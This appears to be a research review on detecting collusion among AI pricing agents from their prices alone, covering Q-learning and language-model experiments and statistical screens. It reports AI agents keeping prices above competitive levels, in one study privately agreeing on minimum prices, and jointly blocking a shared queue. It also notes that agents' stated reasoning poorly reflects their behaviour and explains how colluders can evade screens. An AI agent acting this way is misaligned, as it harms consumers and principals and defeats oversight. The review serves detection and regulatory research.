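# Detecting collective behaviour among AI agents from their outputs alone

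## What an outside observer can see, and what counts as a joint outcome

Companies now let AI agents make many routine decisions, such as what to charge, how much to bid and when to trade. These agents are programs that act for a person or firm without waiting for approval of each step. When several agents interact, they can settle on a result that none of the people behind them asked for, such as a price higher than competition would produce. Competition authorities, researchers and customers rarely see the programs or their instructions. They see prices, bids and posts, and when each appeared. Detecting collective behaviour from outputs alone means inferring from those records what the agents are doing together. Economists have faced much the same task for decades with cartels run by people.

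In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two online booksellers carry the same titles. Shoppers can compare prices easily, so margins are thin. The manager of one shop adopts a program that tries out pricing rules and keeps those that earn more. The manager of the other shop adopts a similar program without knowing about the first. Neither manager understands how the software works or could predict the prices it would set. At first profits dip a little. Then both shops' prices climb and level off, and both managers, pleased with the result, keep their programs running.

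The two programs never exchanged a message, and the managers never spoke. A regulator examining this market from outside finds two series of prices and perhaps some sales figures. The regulator has to work out from these whether the programs are holding each other's prices up or, say, the publishers have raised what they charge both shops.

### Agents, principals and joint outcomes

Harrington defines an artificial agent broadly, as software that carries out operations for people without their intervention and with some knowledge of what they want. This covers a simple learning program as well as a large language model that receives instructions in plain English. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for; in the example, the two booksellers are the principals. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian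 government, add that the agent's actions ultimately count as the principal's.

An output is anything an agent emits that others can record. An outside observer sees the agents' outputs and the public conditions around them, such as wholesale costs or the season, but not their code, instructions, reasoning or internal states. In one respect the observer is better placed than a principal. Each bookseller knows the instructions and profits of only one program, while the regulator can compare both price series. Reid and colleagues point out that some patterns in a population of agents are invisible to any single participant.

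Such a pattern is a joint outcome, meaning something several agents do together that an observer could not detect by looking at any one of them. It most closely resembles a common response, in which each agent reacts separately to the same news. In Harrington's example, a rise in crude oil prices raises wholesale petrol prices, and every filling station in town raises its price by about the same amount at about the same time. The price record would look much the same if one station raised its price as an invitation and the others accepted by following.

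In principle, an observer can distinguish coordination from a common response to shared news by allowing for the news and checking whether the agents' behaviour is still related. If the stations are only passing on the wholesale price, someone who knows that price learns nothing more about one station by looking at another. In practice, an observer can allow only for news that is on record. Agents can also respond to a shock and coordinate at the same time. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports simulations in which two pricing programs that could both observe demand kept profits above the competitive level overall, but charged close to competitive prices when demand was strong. An observer who sampled only those periods would have seen almost no sign of coordination.

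### A market with two sellers

Research on pricing agents has a standard test market, as *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it for programs that learn by trial and error, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, carried it over to language models; in both experiments agents that could not talk to each other came to charge more than the competitive price. Two sellers offer one product each and set their prices at the same moment, round after round. The share of customers who buy from seller *i* is

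$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here *p* is price and *a* is the quality of the product, set at 2. The outside option *a*₀, the appeal of buying from neither seller, is 0. The price sensitivity *μ* is 0.25. Despite the name, a smaller *μ* means customers switch more readily over a small price difference. Each unit costs *c* = 1 to supply, so a seller's profit per round is (*p* − *c*) × *q*.

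The competitive benchmark is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, the pair of prices at which neither seller could earn more that round by changing its own price alone. In this market it requires *p* − *c* = *μ*/(1 − *q*), which gives a price of about 1.47 when the two sellers are identical. That is well above cost because the products differ and some customers will pay extra for the one they prefer. A single owner of both products would charge even more, since a customer who switches from one product to the other still buys from that owner. The condition becomes *p* − *c* = *μ*/*q*₀, where *q*₀ is the share of customers who buy nothing, and the price that maximises joint profit is about 1.92.

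Calvano and colleagues place realised profit on a scale between these two points. With π̄ for the average profit per seller, π^N for profit at the competitive benchmark and π^M for profit at the joint-profit price, the collusion index is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

If both sellers charge 1.70, each sells to about 43% of customers and earns 0.304 per round, so Δ = (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71.

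| Price both sellers charge | Share of customers per seller | Share who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive benchmark) | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.435 | 0.131 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (joint-profit price) | 0.365 | 0.270 | 0.337 | 1 |
| 2.35 | 0.165 | 0.670 | 0.223 | 0 |

A price of 1.70 is only halfway between the benchmarks but brings in 71% of the extra profit, because profit flattens out near its peak. At 2.35, in the last row, so many customers have given up buying that profit is back at the competitive level. The index is then zero, although customers are paying far more than they would under competition. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found this in an experiment with four sellers: markets run entirely by one small GPT model captured none of the monopoly profit, because their prices had drifted above the monopoly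 level. Lee therefore reports a price index alongside Δ.

A change in costs can also mislead an observer who doesn't know about it. If the unit cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10 for both sellers, the competitive price rises from 1.47 to about 1.56. An observer who still assumes a cost of 1.00 will calculate a Δ of about 0.31, even though the sellers are competing as hard as before.

### Four questions that need separate answers

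People use the word "collusion" for several different findings. Four questions lie underneath it, and the answer to one does not settle the others.

*Is the outcome away from the competitive benchmark?* At 1.70 it is, and anyone who knows demand and cost can calculate this. But prices can be high without coordination. Harrington's example is a government price floor. Poor learning can also raise prices. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning programs held back output and so raised prices. The programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits held back even more than the others, though they could neither punish a rival nor be deterred by punishment. Calvano and colleagues suspect that these programs had failed to find their best strategy. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*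 (2024) treats collusion as one kind of high algorithmic pricing, in which several firms' behaviour together keeps prices up.

An observer can ask whether *the agents' outputs depend on each other* after allowing for public conditions. The dependence may lie within a round or run from one round to the next. Harrington defines collusion by dependence between rounds, in which sellers follow strategies that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. In the running example, with both sellers at 1.70, either could cut to 1.57 and raise its profit for that round from 0.304 to 0.321, while the other's fell to 0.235. Fear of a price war may explain why neither does. But prices also rise and fall together under honest competition, since a seller who cares only about the current round will charge 1.57 against a rival at 1.70 and 1.47 against a rival at 1.47.

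*Is the behaviour what a shared objective would produce?* Economists call this the question of conduct: whether sellers maximise their own profit, their joint profit or something in between. Two sellers who both charge 1.92 are pricing exactly as a single owner would, but they need not be reacting to each other. If each program had a fixed price of 1.92 and ignored the market, their prices would match what a shared objective would produce and show no dependence on each other.

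*Did anyone intend it?* Prices and bids provide less evidence on this question than on the other three. In explicit collusion, the parties tell each other, openly or in secret, what they will do. In tacit collusion, companies keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or message, which they do by watching and matching one another, according to Sethi (2026) in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*. The distinction matters a great deal in law because courts generally look for an agreement. Harrington's managers wanted higher profits and weren't thinking about the other shop's software, so any intention to coordinate would have to be the programs' own. Fish and colleagues call the "intentions" of language models opaque even to the companies that build them. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, consider it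 nearly impossible to prove whether such a model meant to coordinate or reached a profitable state by accident.

### False positives, power and joint distributions

A statistical test is a rule for deciding when a record looks suspicious enough to flag. Its false-positive rate is the chance that it flags innocent behaviour, and its power is the chance that it flags the behaviour it is meant to find. A test that flagged every record would have perfect power but would be useless, so testers usually fix a tolerable false-positive rate, often 5%, and then try to maximise power.

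In each of two towns, two sellers set their prices every morning by coin toss, charging 1.50 for heads and 1.70 for tails. In the first town each seller tosses a separate coin, while in the second both use the same toss. A single seller's record looks the same in either town, with about half the days at 1.50, half at 1.70, and no pattern from day to day. This distribution of one seller's prices, taken alone, is called the marginal distribution. The joint distribution describes how the two sellers' prices vary together, and it differs between the towns. The two prices match on about half of all days with separate coins and on every day with a shared coin.

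A simple test is to watch the pair for 20 days and flag it if the prices match on 15 or more. Sellers with separate coins will reach 15 matches about 2% of the time, which is the false-positive rate. If a pair coordinates loosely, so that its prices match on 80% of days, the test will catch it about 80% of the time. A test that uses only one seller's record cannot detect coordination, because that record has the same distribution in both towns. Any rule applied to it will flag the coordinating seller exactly as often as the innocent one, so the test's power equals its false-positive rate, however long the record is.

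Dependence of this sort can cost somebody money without changing either marginal distribution. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an auction in which the highest bid wins and the seller receives that amount. Each of two bidders is equally likely to bid any amount between 0 and 1. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always bid the same amount, it averages 1/2, so the seller loses a quarter of the revenue even though the distribution of each bidder's own bids is the same in both cases.

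The 2% figure above assumes that innocent sellers' prices are statistically independent. But two innocent sellers might both charge 1.70 whenever the weather is fine, because more people are out shopping. Their prices would then match on every fine day, and the test would flag them each time. A false-positive rate therefore means little until the tester has specified how innocent sellers behave, including which shocks they share.

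### Levels of access

An investigator with access only to outputs can see all the agents' prices, bids, posts and timings, along with public conditions. An agent's own transcript adds what that agent observed, did and earned in each round, which is enough to check whether it kept passing up better options. Language models also produce stated reasoning, the text they write before they act. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared that text with actual pricing for nine models in the two-seller market. They found no significant relation between how collusive a model was and how well its stated reasoning matched the dependencies in its behaviour, and concluded that reading the reasoning is not a sufficient safeguard by itself.

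The next level down is code and instructions, which can be surprisingly uninformative. A learning program's code specifies how it will experiment but not which pricing rule it will end up with. Fish and colleagues changed a few harmless-looking phrases in their models' instructions and got markedly different prices. The last level is the model's internal states, the numbers its network computes while producing an answer, which researchers are still learning to interpret.

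Outsiders seldom get beyond the first level. Firms typically do not disclose details of their pricing software, as Calvano and colleagues note, and they have some reason not to. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients against publishing anything about their pricing algorithms, in case a regulator treats the publication as a signal to competitors. Detection from outputs alone therefore relies on the public record. As Fish and colleagues observe, prices show only what happened, not threats that nobody had occasion to carry out. Two sellers may charge 1.70 for a year because each would start a price war if the other cut its price, or because neither program has ever tried a lower one. An observer cannot tell these cases apart from the price record until one seller cuts its price.

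## How AI agents reach joint outcomes that nobody specified

Two sellers might both charge 1.70 for several reasons. They may fear a price war, or they may have failed to experiment. One may be adapting carefully to a rival that never reacts, or both may be language models that opened high and then left their prices alone. Each cause leaves different traces in the price record.

### Learned reward and punishment

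Calvano and colleagues ran their 2020 experiments with Q-learning, an older method in which a program keeps a table of scores. Each row is a situation and each column a price. The entry *Q*(*s*, *p*) is the program's estimate of all the profit it will earn if it charges *p* in situation *s* and prices well afterwards. If the program remembers one round, the situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last time. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After every round the program revises one of them:

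$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here *π* is the profit just earned and *s*′ is the new situation. The learning rate *α* sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor *δ* is how much a unit of profit next round is worth now.

This rule can teach a program not to undercut its rival. Suppose *α* = 0.15, *δ* = 0.95 and two sellers each charge 1.70, earning 0.304 a round. Holding that price forever is worth 0.304 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.08. If one program's entry for cutting to 1.57 is 6.10, slightly higher than the value of holding, the program cuts and earns 0.321. The rival then drops to 1.47, both sellers earn 0.223 for one round, and both return to 1.70. If the table already has the right value for what follows the cut, which is 0.223 + 0.95 × 6.08 = 6.00, the entry falls from 6.10 to 6.088. After a second attempt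 it falls to 6.078, below the value of holding. One round of low prices is enough because it reduces the program's earnings by 0.081, nearly five times the 0.017 it gained from the cut.

In most rounds the program picks the price with the highest score, but with a small probability it picks one at random, so that it also learns what happens after prices that look bad. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each set of conditions, each lasting until behaviour settled. This usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds, although prices began to rise much earlier. Prices typically settled somewhat below the joint-profit price and far above the competitive benchmark, so Δ was well above 0 but below 1. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too. Both kept their prices low for a limited time, then gradually raised them to their earlier levels.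 Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose but remained substantial with three or four, and it persisted when sellers had different costs or demand changed randomly.

This process leaves a recognisable trace in which prices fall together and then recover slowly. But programs that have finished learning and stopped experimenting have no reason to cut prices, so their prices usually stay flat and high. To see the punishment, an observer has to wait for an accidental price cut or provoke one.

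### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can be high even when no seller threatens another and every seller pursues its own interest. This contradicts the view, held by Harrington and many other economists, that collusion requires punishment. They argue that if prices are high without threats, some seller must be failing to pursue its own interest.

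Their basic market is simpler than the one with Calvano's demand curve. Two sellers with no costs choose prices between 0 and 1. The one with the lower price makes the whole sale, and they split it if their prices are equal. Buyers always buy, so a monopolist would charge 1. Competition drives the price almost to 0, because each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other.

The first seller to enter, the learner, installs a no-regret algorithm. Such an algorithm guarantees that, over a long run of *T* rounds, the seller earns almost as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the same rival:

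$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x_t, y_t) \;\ge\; \max_{x} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(x, y_t) - r(T), \qquad \frac{r(T)}{T} \to 0$$

Here *x* is the learner's price, *y* the rival's, *u* the learner's profit and *r*(*T*) the permitted shortfall. This property is sensible for pricing software and encodes no threat.

If the second seller draws a price at random between 0 and 1 every round and ignores the learner, a learner who charges *p* makes the sale with probability 1 − *p*. Its average earnings are *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.5, so the no-regret guarantee forces it to charge about 0.5 in nearly every round. The learner then earns 0.25 per round and the random seller earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

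The second seller could instead use any method that earns at least as much as random pricing. Call its average profit *c*. To average *c*, it must have charged at least *c*/2 in at least a fraction *c*/2 of rounds. The learner could therefore have earned at least *c*²/8 per round by charging a fixed *c*/2, so the guarantee ensures that it earns about that much or more. Both sellers profit, and neither has much reason to replace its software.

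The achievable prices are high, even though the constants in the proof are small. For price grids of up to 200 steps, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best fixed distribution for the second seller and found an average price of about 2/*e*, or 74% of the monopoly price. A short calculation gives the same figure. Suppose the second seller draws its prices so that the chance of exceeding *p* is 1/(*ep*) for every *p* from 0.37 up to 1. The learner then earns *p* × 1/(*ep*) = 1/*e* at any price in that range. A little extra probability at the top makes the learner prefer a price just below 1. The second seller undercuts that price in about 63% of rounds and also earns 1/*e*, which brings the total to 2/*e*.

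This arrangement can even be an equilibrium between algorithms. Suppose the learner also has negligible calibrated regret, meaning that it could not have earned noticeably more by consistently replacing each price it chose with another. Then neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. The second seller does not react, so it cannot punish the learner.

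The high-price result depends on the two sellers behaving differently. If both have negligible calibrated regret, prices become competitive. In the basic market, the same happens when both use one of several common no-regret methods. The highest price in use is never the best reply to a rival who charges no more, so both sellers abandon it, then the next highest, and so on. The high-price result also assumes that total demand never shrinks, though it also holds in a market where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, if buyers are sensitive enough to price.

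One seller's prices would look like repeated draws from the same distribution, unrelated to anything the other had done, so a search for retaliation by that seller would find none. But the seller would appear to be giving up profit. Against a learner that keeps its price at 0.5, the random seller earns 0.125 a round, when a steady price of 0.49 would have won every sale, at least until the learner adapted. Whether this is collusion depends partly on the definition. It does not meet Harrington's reward-and-punishment test, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition may need to expand.

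### Learning that stalls

Prices can also stay high because programs learn badly. Suppose a program once tried 1.57 while its rival was charging 1.47, and earned 0.213. Later both sellers drift up to 1.70 and earn 0.304 each. The program has recorded 0.304 for the higher price and 0.213 for the lower one, so it keeps charging 1.70. A cut to 1.57 would now earn 0.321, but a program that has stopped experimenting won't discover this. Abada and Lambin, whose work Arunachaleswaran and colleagues review, produced high prices from programs that kept too little information to retaliate against a rival's price cut. The prices rose when the researchers limited how much the programs could experiment.

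Identical programs can also share an error. Two copies of a program that contains no randomness always try the same price at the same moment. Each earns 0.223 when both charge 1.47, 0.304 when both charge 1.70 and 0.337 when both charge 1.92. Neither ever charges less than its rival, so neither has data on undercutting, and 1.92 appears to be the best price. Hansen and colleagues, in another study that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss, showed how this symmetry hides the benefit of undercutting. It leaves an unusually clear pattern in the prices, because the two sellers change price together, by the same amount, even while they are still experimenting.

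Ordinary revenue-management software can produce a related error. Calvano and colleagues cite work by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt on programs that estimate demand without accounting for competitors. If a rival happens to raise its price when the program does, few customers leave, and the program underestimates how sensitive customers are to price. It then charges more.

Learning programs can settle on high prices even in markets where real collusion is impossible by design or could not be an equilibrium. These are the clearest cases of what *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls spurious collusion. In genuine collusion, the programs have learned strategies that make undercutting unprofitable. Which kind arises depends on how much the programs explore and in what way. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues)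 distinguishes random from mechanical exploration and argues that programs that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

Lambin, an economist at ESSEC Business School, disagrees. He argues that prices rise because the programs learn at the same time, and that the apparent reward and punishment schemes are spurious. A dip after a price cut could be the threat that holds prices up, or it could be an accident of the table, because the cut creates a pair of prices that the program has rarely met and it falls back on whatever entry it has for that pair. To tell which, an investigator needs to know whether the cut would have been profitable after the rival's reaction. Price records from a settled market seldom contain enough cuts for an investigator to establish this.

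Calvano and colleagues argue that the distinction matters in practice because firms would soon discard a program that grossly failed to optimise, so spurious collusion should not last. But two sellers stuck at 1.70 earn 36% more than they would under competition, so a manager who looks only at profit would think the software was working.

The same problem of interpretation arises in financial markets. Fish and colleagues cite a Wharton research paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, which found that speculators trading with Q-learning can sustain profits above the competitive level. These profits could come from learned punishment or from errors the traders share, and the size of the profit does not show which.

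### Language models told to seek profit

Q-learning programs need long and costly training, which limits their use by real firms, whereas a language model is already trained. Fish and colleagues placed two copies of GPT-4 in the two-seller market for 300 rounds at a time. Every round, each copy received its unit cost, up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous round, but not the demand formula.

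The experiment used two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit. One repeated that aim, while the other added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Neither suggested cooperating or retaliating. Prices ended above the competitive benchmark under both. With the instructions that only stressed profit, the two sellers' joint profit was close to the maximum, and in some runs their prices were higher than the level that would have maximised it.

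Fish and colleagues tested whether the content of a model's notes affected the prices it set. They rewound past runs to an early round, replaced the model's notes with a single sentence, and let it set a price again. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised prices by 0.039 on average, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Since both changes also erased the model's other notes, the opposite effects are good evidence that the content mattered. But the effects were small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war.

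An outside observer would have the prices but not the notes. Fish and colleagues measured how each seller's price varied with both sellers' prices in the previous round. Under the profit-only instructions, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the seller's price was about 1 cent lower in the next round, and the effect then faded. Under the other instructions, the response was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with reward and punishment, but it is also consistent with many other explanations. In the same market, a seller that chose the most profitable price for a single round, given the rival's last price, would respond to a 10-cent cut by lowering its own price about 4 cents, without intending to punish.

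Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether such prices survive when the agents differ. They used a version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters and ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. Their starting point is a standard condition from the theory of repeated games. If a cut would bring permanent competition, a seller holds a high price only if its discount factor is at least

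$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{\text{hold}}}{\pi^{\text{cut}} - \pi^{N}}$$

In the two-seller market, the threshold discount factor is about 0.17 for a price of 1.70 and 0.39 for a price of 1.92, assuming the most profitable price cut in each case. Keppo and colleagues stated the discount factor in the agents' instructions. Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive benchmark of 1.47. Two agents told to care only about the current round settled at the benchmark.

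A patient agent paired with a short-sighted one reached a price of 1.62, 10% above the competitive price. The theory predicts no collusion for this pair, because future punishment does not deter a seller with a discount factor of zero. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. The short-sighted agent's best single-round reply to 1.65 was about 1.55, so it was overpricing, which cost it less than 1% of its profit. Some of this pair's 10% rise may therefore come from imprecise optimisation. When one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, the rise was 7%.

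Prices never settled when a language model faced a Q-learning program. The language model kept trying to hold a steady price while the Q-learner jumped between price levels. After 1,000 rounds, the lower of the two prices was on average 2% above the benchmark if the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8% above if it was still learning.

Keppo and colleagues also raised the number of patient sellers from two to five. They reported price rises of 22%, 36%, 11% and 3%, all measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers grows, so those percentages understate the rise in the larger markets. The table shows each rise measured against the competitive price for that number of sellers.

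| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive benchmark | Joint-profit price | Rise above benchmark | Share of the way to joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

Three sellers reached the price that maximizes their joint profit. Groups of four and five charged well below that, but even the five sellers stayed clearly above the competitive price. Their prices never settled, and the figure reported for them is the lowest price in the final round, so their average price was higher.

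The outcome can depend on the model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller test with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the joint-profit price. Δ was only about 0.14 because so many customers stopped buying. Adding an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price to 1.04, barely above cost.

### Markets of mixed models

Lee varied which models the sellers used. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, and each seller used a small, cheap model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek. Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each. When all four sellers used the same model, average Δ was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT.

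Mixing models did not reliably lower these figures. Δ averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Markets with two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, higher than markets with either model alone. Markets with one seller of each kind averaged 0.02, and half of those runs ended near the competitive level. This last result was the only individual effect of mixing that was statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons.

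Lee's price records suggest that the sellers' opening prices largely determined where prices ended up. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the joint-profit price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stayed at the level they had reached. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at 3.00 throughout and earned less than half the competitive profit, while describing a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

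Sellers rarely punished undercutting once prices had settled. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18%. In markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the DeepSeek sellers consistently priced about six cents lower and took a larger share of the profit. This need not contradict what Fish and colleagues found, since a model may hold its price because of a warning about price wars in its notes, even if its rival would never have started one.

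Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile, while Lee concludes that differences as such do not reduce it. These conclusions are mostly compatible because the studies varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed the agents' aims, information and learning method, whereas Lee changed only the model. The closest comparison in the earlier experiments paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one. There too the price barely moved, ending 21% above the benchmark, though the agents took more than twice as long to settle. Lee's GPT sellers, however, had much the same effect as the Q-learner. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT in the market settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

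The studies conflict on policy. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm, but Lee's Gemini and Claude markets show that buying from different vendors may achieve nothing or make matters worse. Having more sellers is also a weaker safeguard than the earlier results implied, since four Claude sellers came much closer to the joint-profit price than four DeepSeek-R1 sellers had.

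Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents pay the same wholesale price and each seeks its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Matching alone is weak evidence that prices were high, because identical sellers in a price war also end up at the same price. But it does show that agents can align their prices using only a public list.

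Agents can also reach such joint outcomes outside pricing, and these can hurt the agents' own principals. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. Each set up programs that submitted requests around 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Agents built on the same model tend to react alike, so they all used a tactic that might have worked for one agent alone, and together they blocked the queue.

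| Route | Trace in the outputs | Is punishment involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward and punishment | High, steady prices; after a cut, a shared dip and a gradual recovery | Yes, though Lambin disputes that it is genuine |
| A no-regret learner facing a seller that never reacts | One seller's prices resemble random draws from a fixed distribution; the other settles on a high price | No |
| Stalled or shared learning errors | High prices that leave a profitable cut untried; identical programs may change price in step | No |
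| Language models told to seek profit | High prices within tens or hundreds of rounds, often matching to the cent; the level depends on the model, its instructions and its opening price | Unclear: weak responses to rivals' prices in Fish and colleagues, little late retaliation in Lee |

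## Price levels and price patterns as evidence

An observer who suspects that two sellers charge too much can compare their price with the competitive benchmark. The observer computes the benchmark from the cost of supplying one more unit and an estimated model of how sales respond to price, then subtracts it from the price the sellers charge. In the two-seller market with a unit cost of 1, a price of 1.70 is 0.23, or 15%, above the benchmark of 1.47.

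The result depends heavily on the cost figure. At a price of 1.70, each seller serves 43.5% of customers, whatever its costs. A competitive seller with that share adds a markup of 0.25 / (1 − 0.435), or 0.44, to its unit cost. So if the unit cost is 1.26, competition produces a price of 1.70.

| Unit cost | Competitive price | Excess at a price of 1.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.23 (15%) |
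| 1.10 | 1.56 | 0.14 (9%) |
| 1.20 | 1.65 | 0.05 (3%) |
| 1.26 | 1.70 | none |

The observer would see the same prices and sales in all four cases, and so could not tell which one is true even with a longer record.

Unit cost is hard to learn from outside a company. Company accounts mostly show average cost, which includes rent and other expenses that do not change with one more sale. Some costs do not appear in accounts. Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, gives the example of road contractors, who may bid higher when they are busy because a job they win today can use up the capacity for a more profitable one later. An investigator who ignored that lost opportunity would mistake a sensible bid for an overcharge.

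Investigators can instead take the benchmark from similar firms that nobody suspects, or from the same firms in an earlier period. They then don't need to know the cost itself, but they have to assume that costs and demand were alike in both cases, or adjust for the differences.

### Screens that need no cost data

Harrington describes screening as triage. A screen picks out markets that deserve a closer look, and investigators then collect data on cost and demand to see whether competition could explain what they found. Some screens need only prices or market shares, because they are based on patterns that would be odd under competition at any price level. Harrington's suggested signs include changes in how much prices and market shares vary, and in how prices follow costs.

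Unusually steady prices are one such sign. Cartel members have a reason to leave prices alone, because the others may mistake any cut for cheating. Sellers who priced like a single owner would also react less to changes in cost. Suppose that unit cost in the two-seller market alternates between 1.00 and 1.10. Competitive sellers would then alternate between prices of 1.47 and 1.56, and a single owner between 1.92 and 1.95. The single owner's price changes less because more than a quarter of customers already buy nothing at those prices, and a larger increase would drive away too many more. The coefficient of variation, a common measure of variability, is the standard deviation of the price divided by its average. It is about 3% for the competitors and 0.7% for the single owner.

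Competitive sellers also keep their prices steady when their costs are steady, for instance under a long supply contract. Many AI agents keep theirs steady because a program that has finished learning tends to repeat the same price, whether high or low. A screen for steady prices also misses some high prices. In the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues analysed, one seller draws its price at random every round, so prices vary widely even though they average about 74% of the monopoly level.

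Sellers who know about this screen can defeat it cheaply because profit barely changes near the joint-profit price. If both sellers alternated between 6 cents above that price and 6 cents below it, their prices would vary as much as the competing sellers' prices do, and they would lose less than 1% of their profit.

Steady market shares can point to a cartel that has divided up the customers. Fixed shares also help its members enforce the agreement, because a seller that secretly undercuts the others will gain share. Under competition, shares shift whenever one seller gets an advantage. For example, if two competing sellers each have 47% of the market and one's unit cost falls to 0.90 while the other's stays at 1.00, the lower-cost seller's share rises to 51% and the other's falls to 44%.

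Stable market shares can suggest collusion, but they also occur where customers rarely switch sellers. They are almost useless as evidence about identical AI agents, because two identical sellers charging the same price split sales equally whether that price is 1.47, 1.70 or 1.92. A cartel that expects investigators to look at shares can also let them drift from month to month and even them out over the year, though sellers who cannot communicate would find this harder to arrange.

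The third sign is a weak response to cost. When unit cost rose by 10 cents in the example, competitors raised their prices by 9 cents and the single owner by about 3. But this gap depends on the shape of demand and can reverse. If a 1% price rise always lost a seller 2% of its sales, a monopolist would charge twice its unit cost, so it would raise its price by 20 cents when cost rose by 10. Firms whose competition had driven the price down to cost would raise theirs by only 10. Honest sellers may also respond weakly because they bought their stock in advance or because changing prices is inconvenient.

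Hagman (2024) tested this sign in the German petrol market in a student paper, *Collusion and Price Transmission*. He classified pairs of brands as collusive by checking how prices varied with the brand of nearby stations. The stations classified as collusive responded to rises and falls in crude oil prices no differently from the rest. Either collusion does not weaken the response to cost in this market, or his classification did not identify collusion.

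Colluding sellers can evade all three screens with the same strategy. Harrington points out that colluding bidders can pass statistical tests of competition by calculating their competitive bids and raising them all by the same proportion. In the two-seller market, both sellers could multiply the competitive price by 1.154, which gives 1.70 when unit cost is 1.00 and 1.80 when it is 1.10. Their prices would vary by the same 3% as before, their shares would stay equal, and they would pass on slightly more of the cost increase than competitors do. Only the price level would reveal the collusion, and judging that level requires the cost data that the screens were supposed to make unnecessary. Screens that examine one seller at a time also cannot detect coordination that changes only how sellers' prices vary together.

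### Sudden changes in pricing

Prices can change abruptly when a cartel begins or ends. Economists call a lasting change of this kind a structural break. Harrington cites the Oklahoma Highway Department, which began to receive identical bids for asphalt only some time after the refiners had formed a trade association. Investigators can also look for a break when suspected firms learn of an investigation, since a cartel may then collapse.

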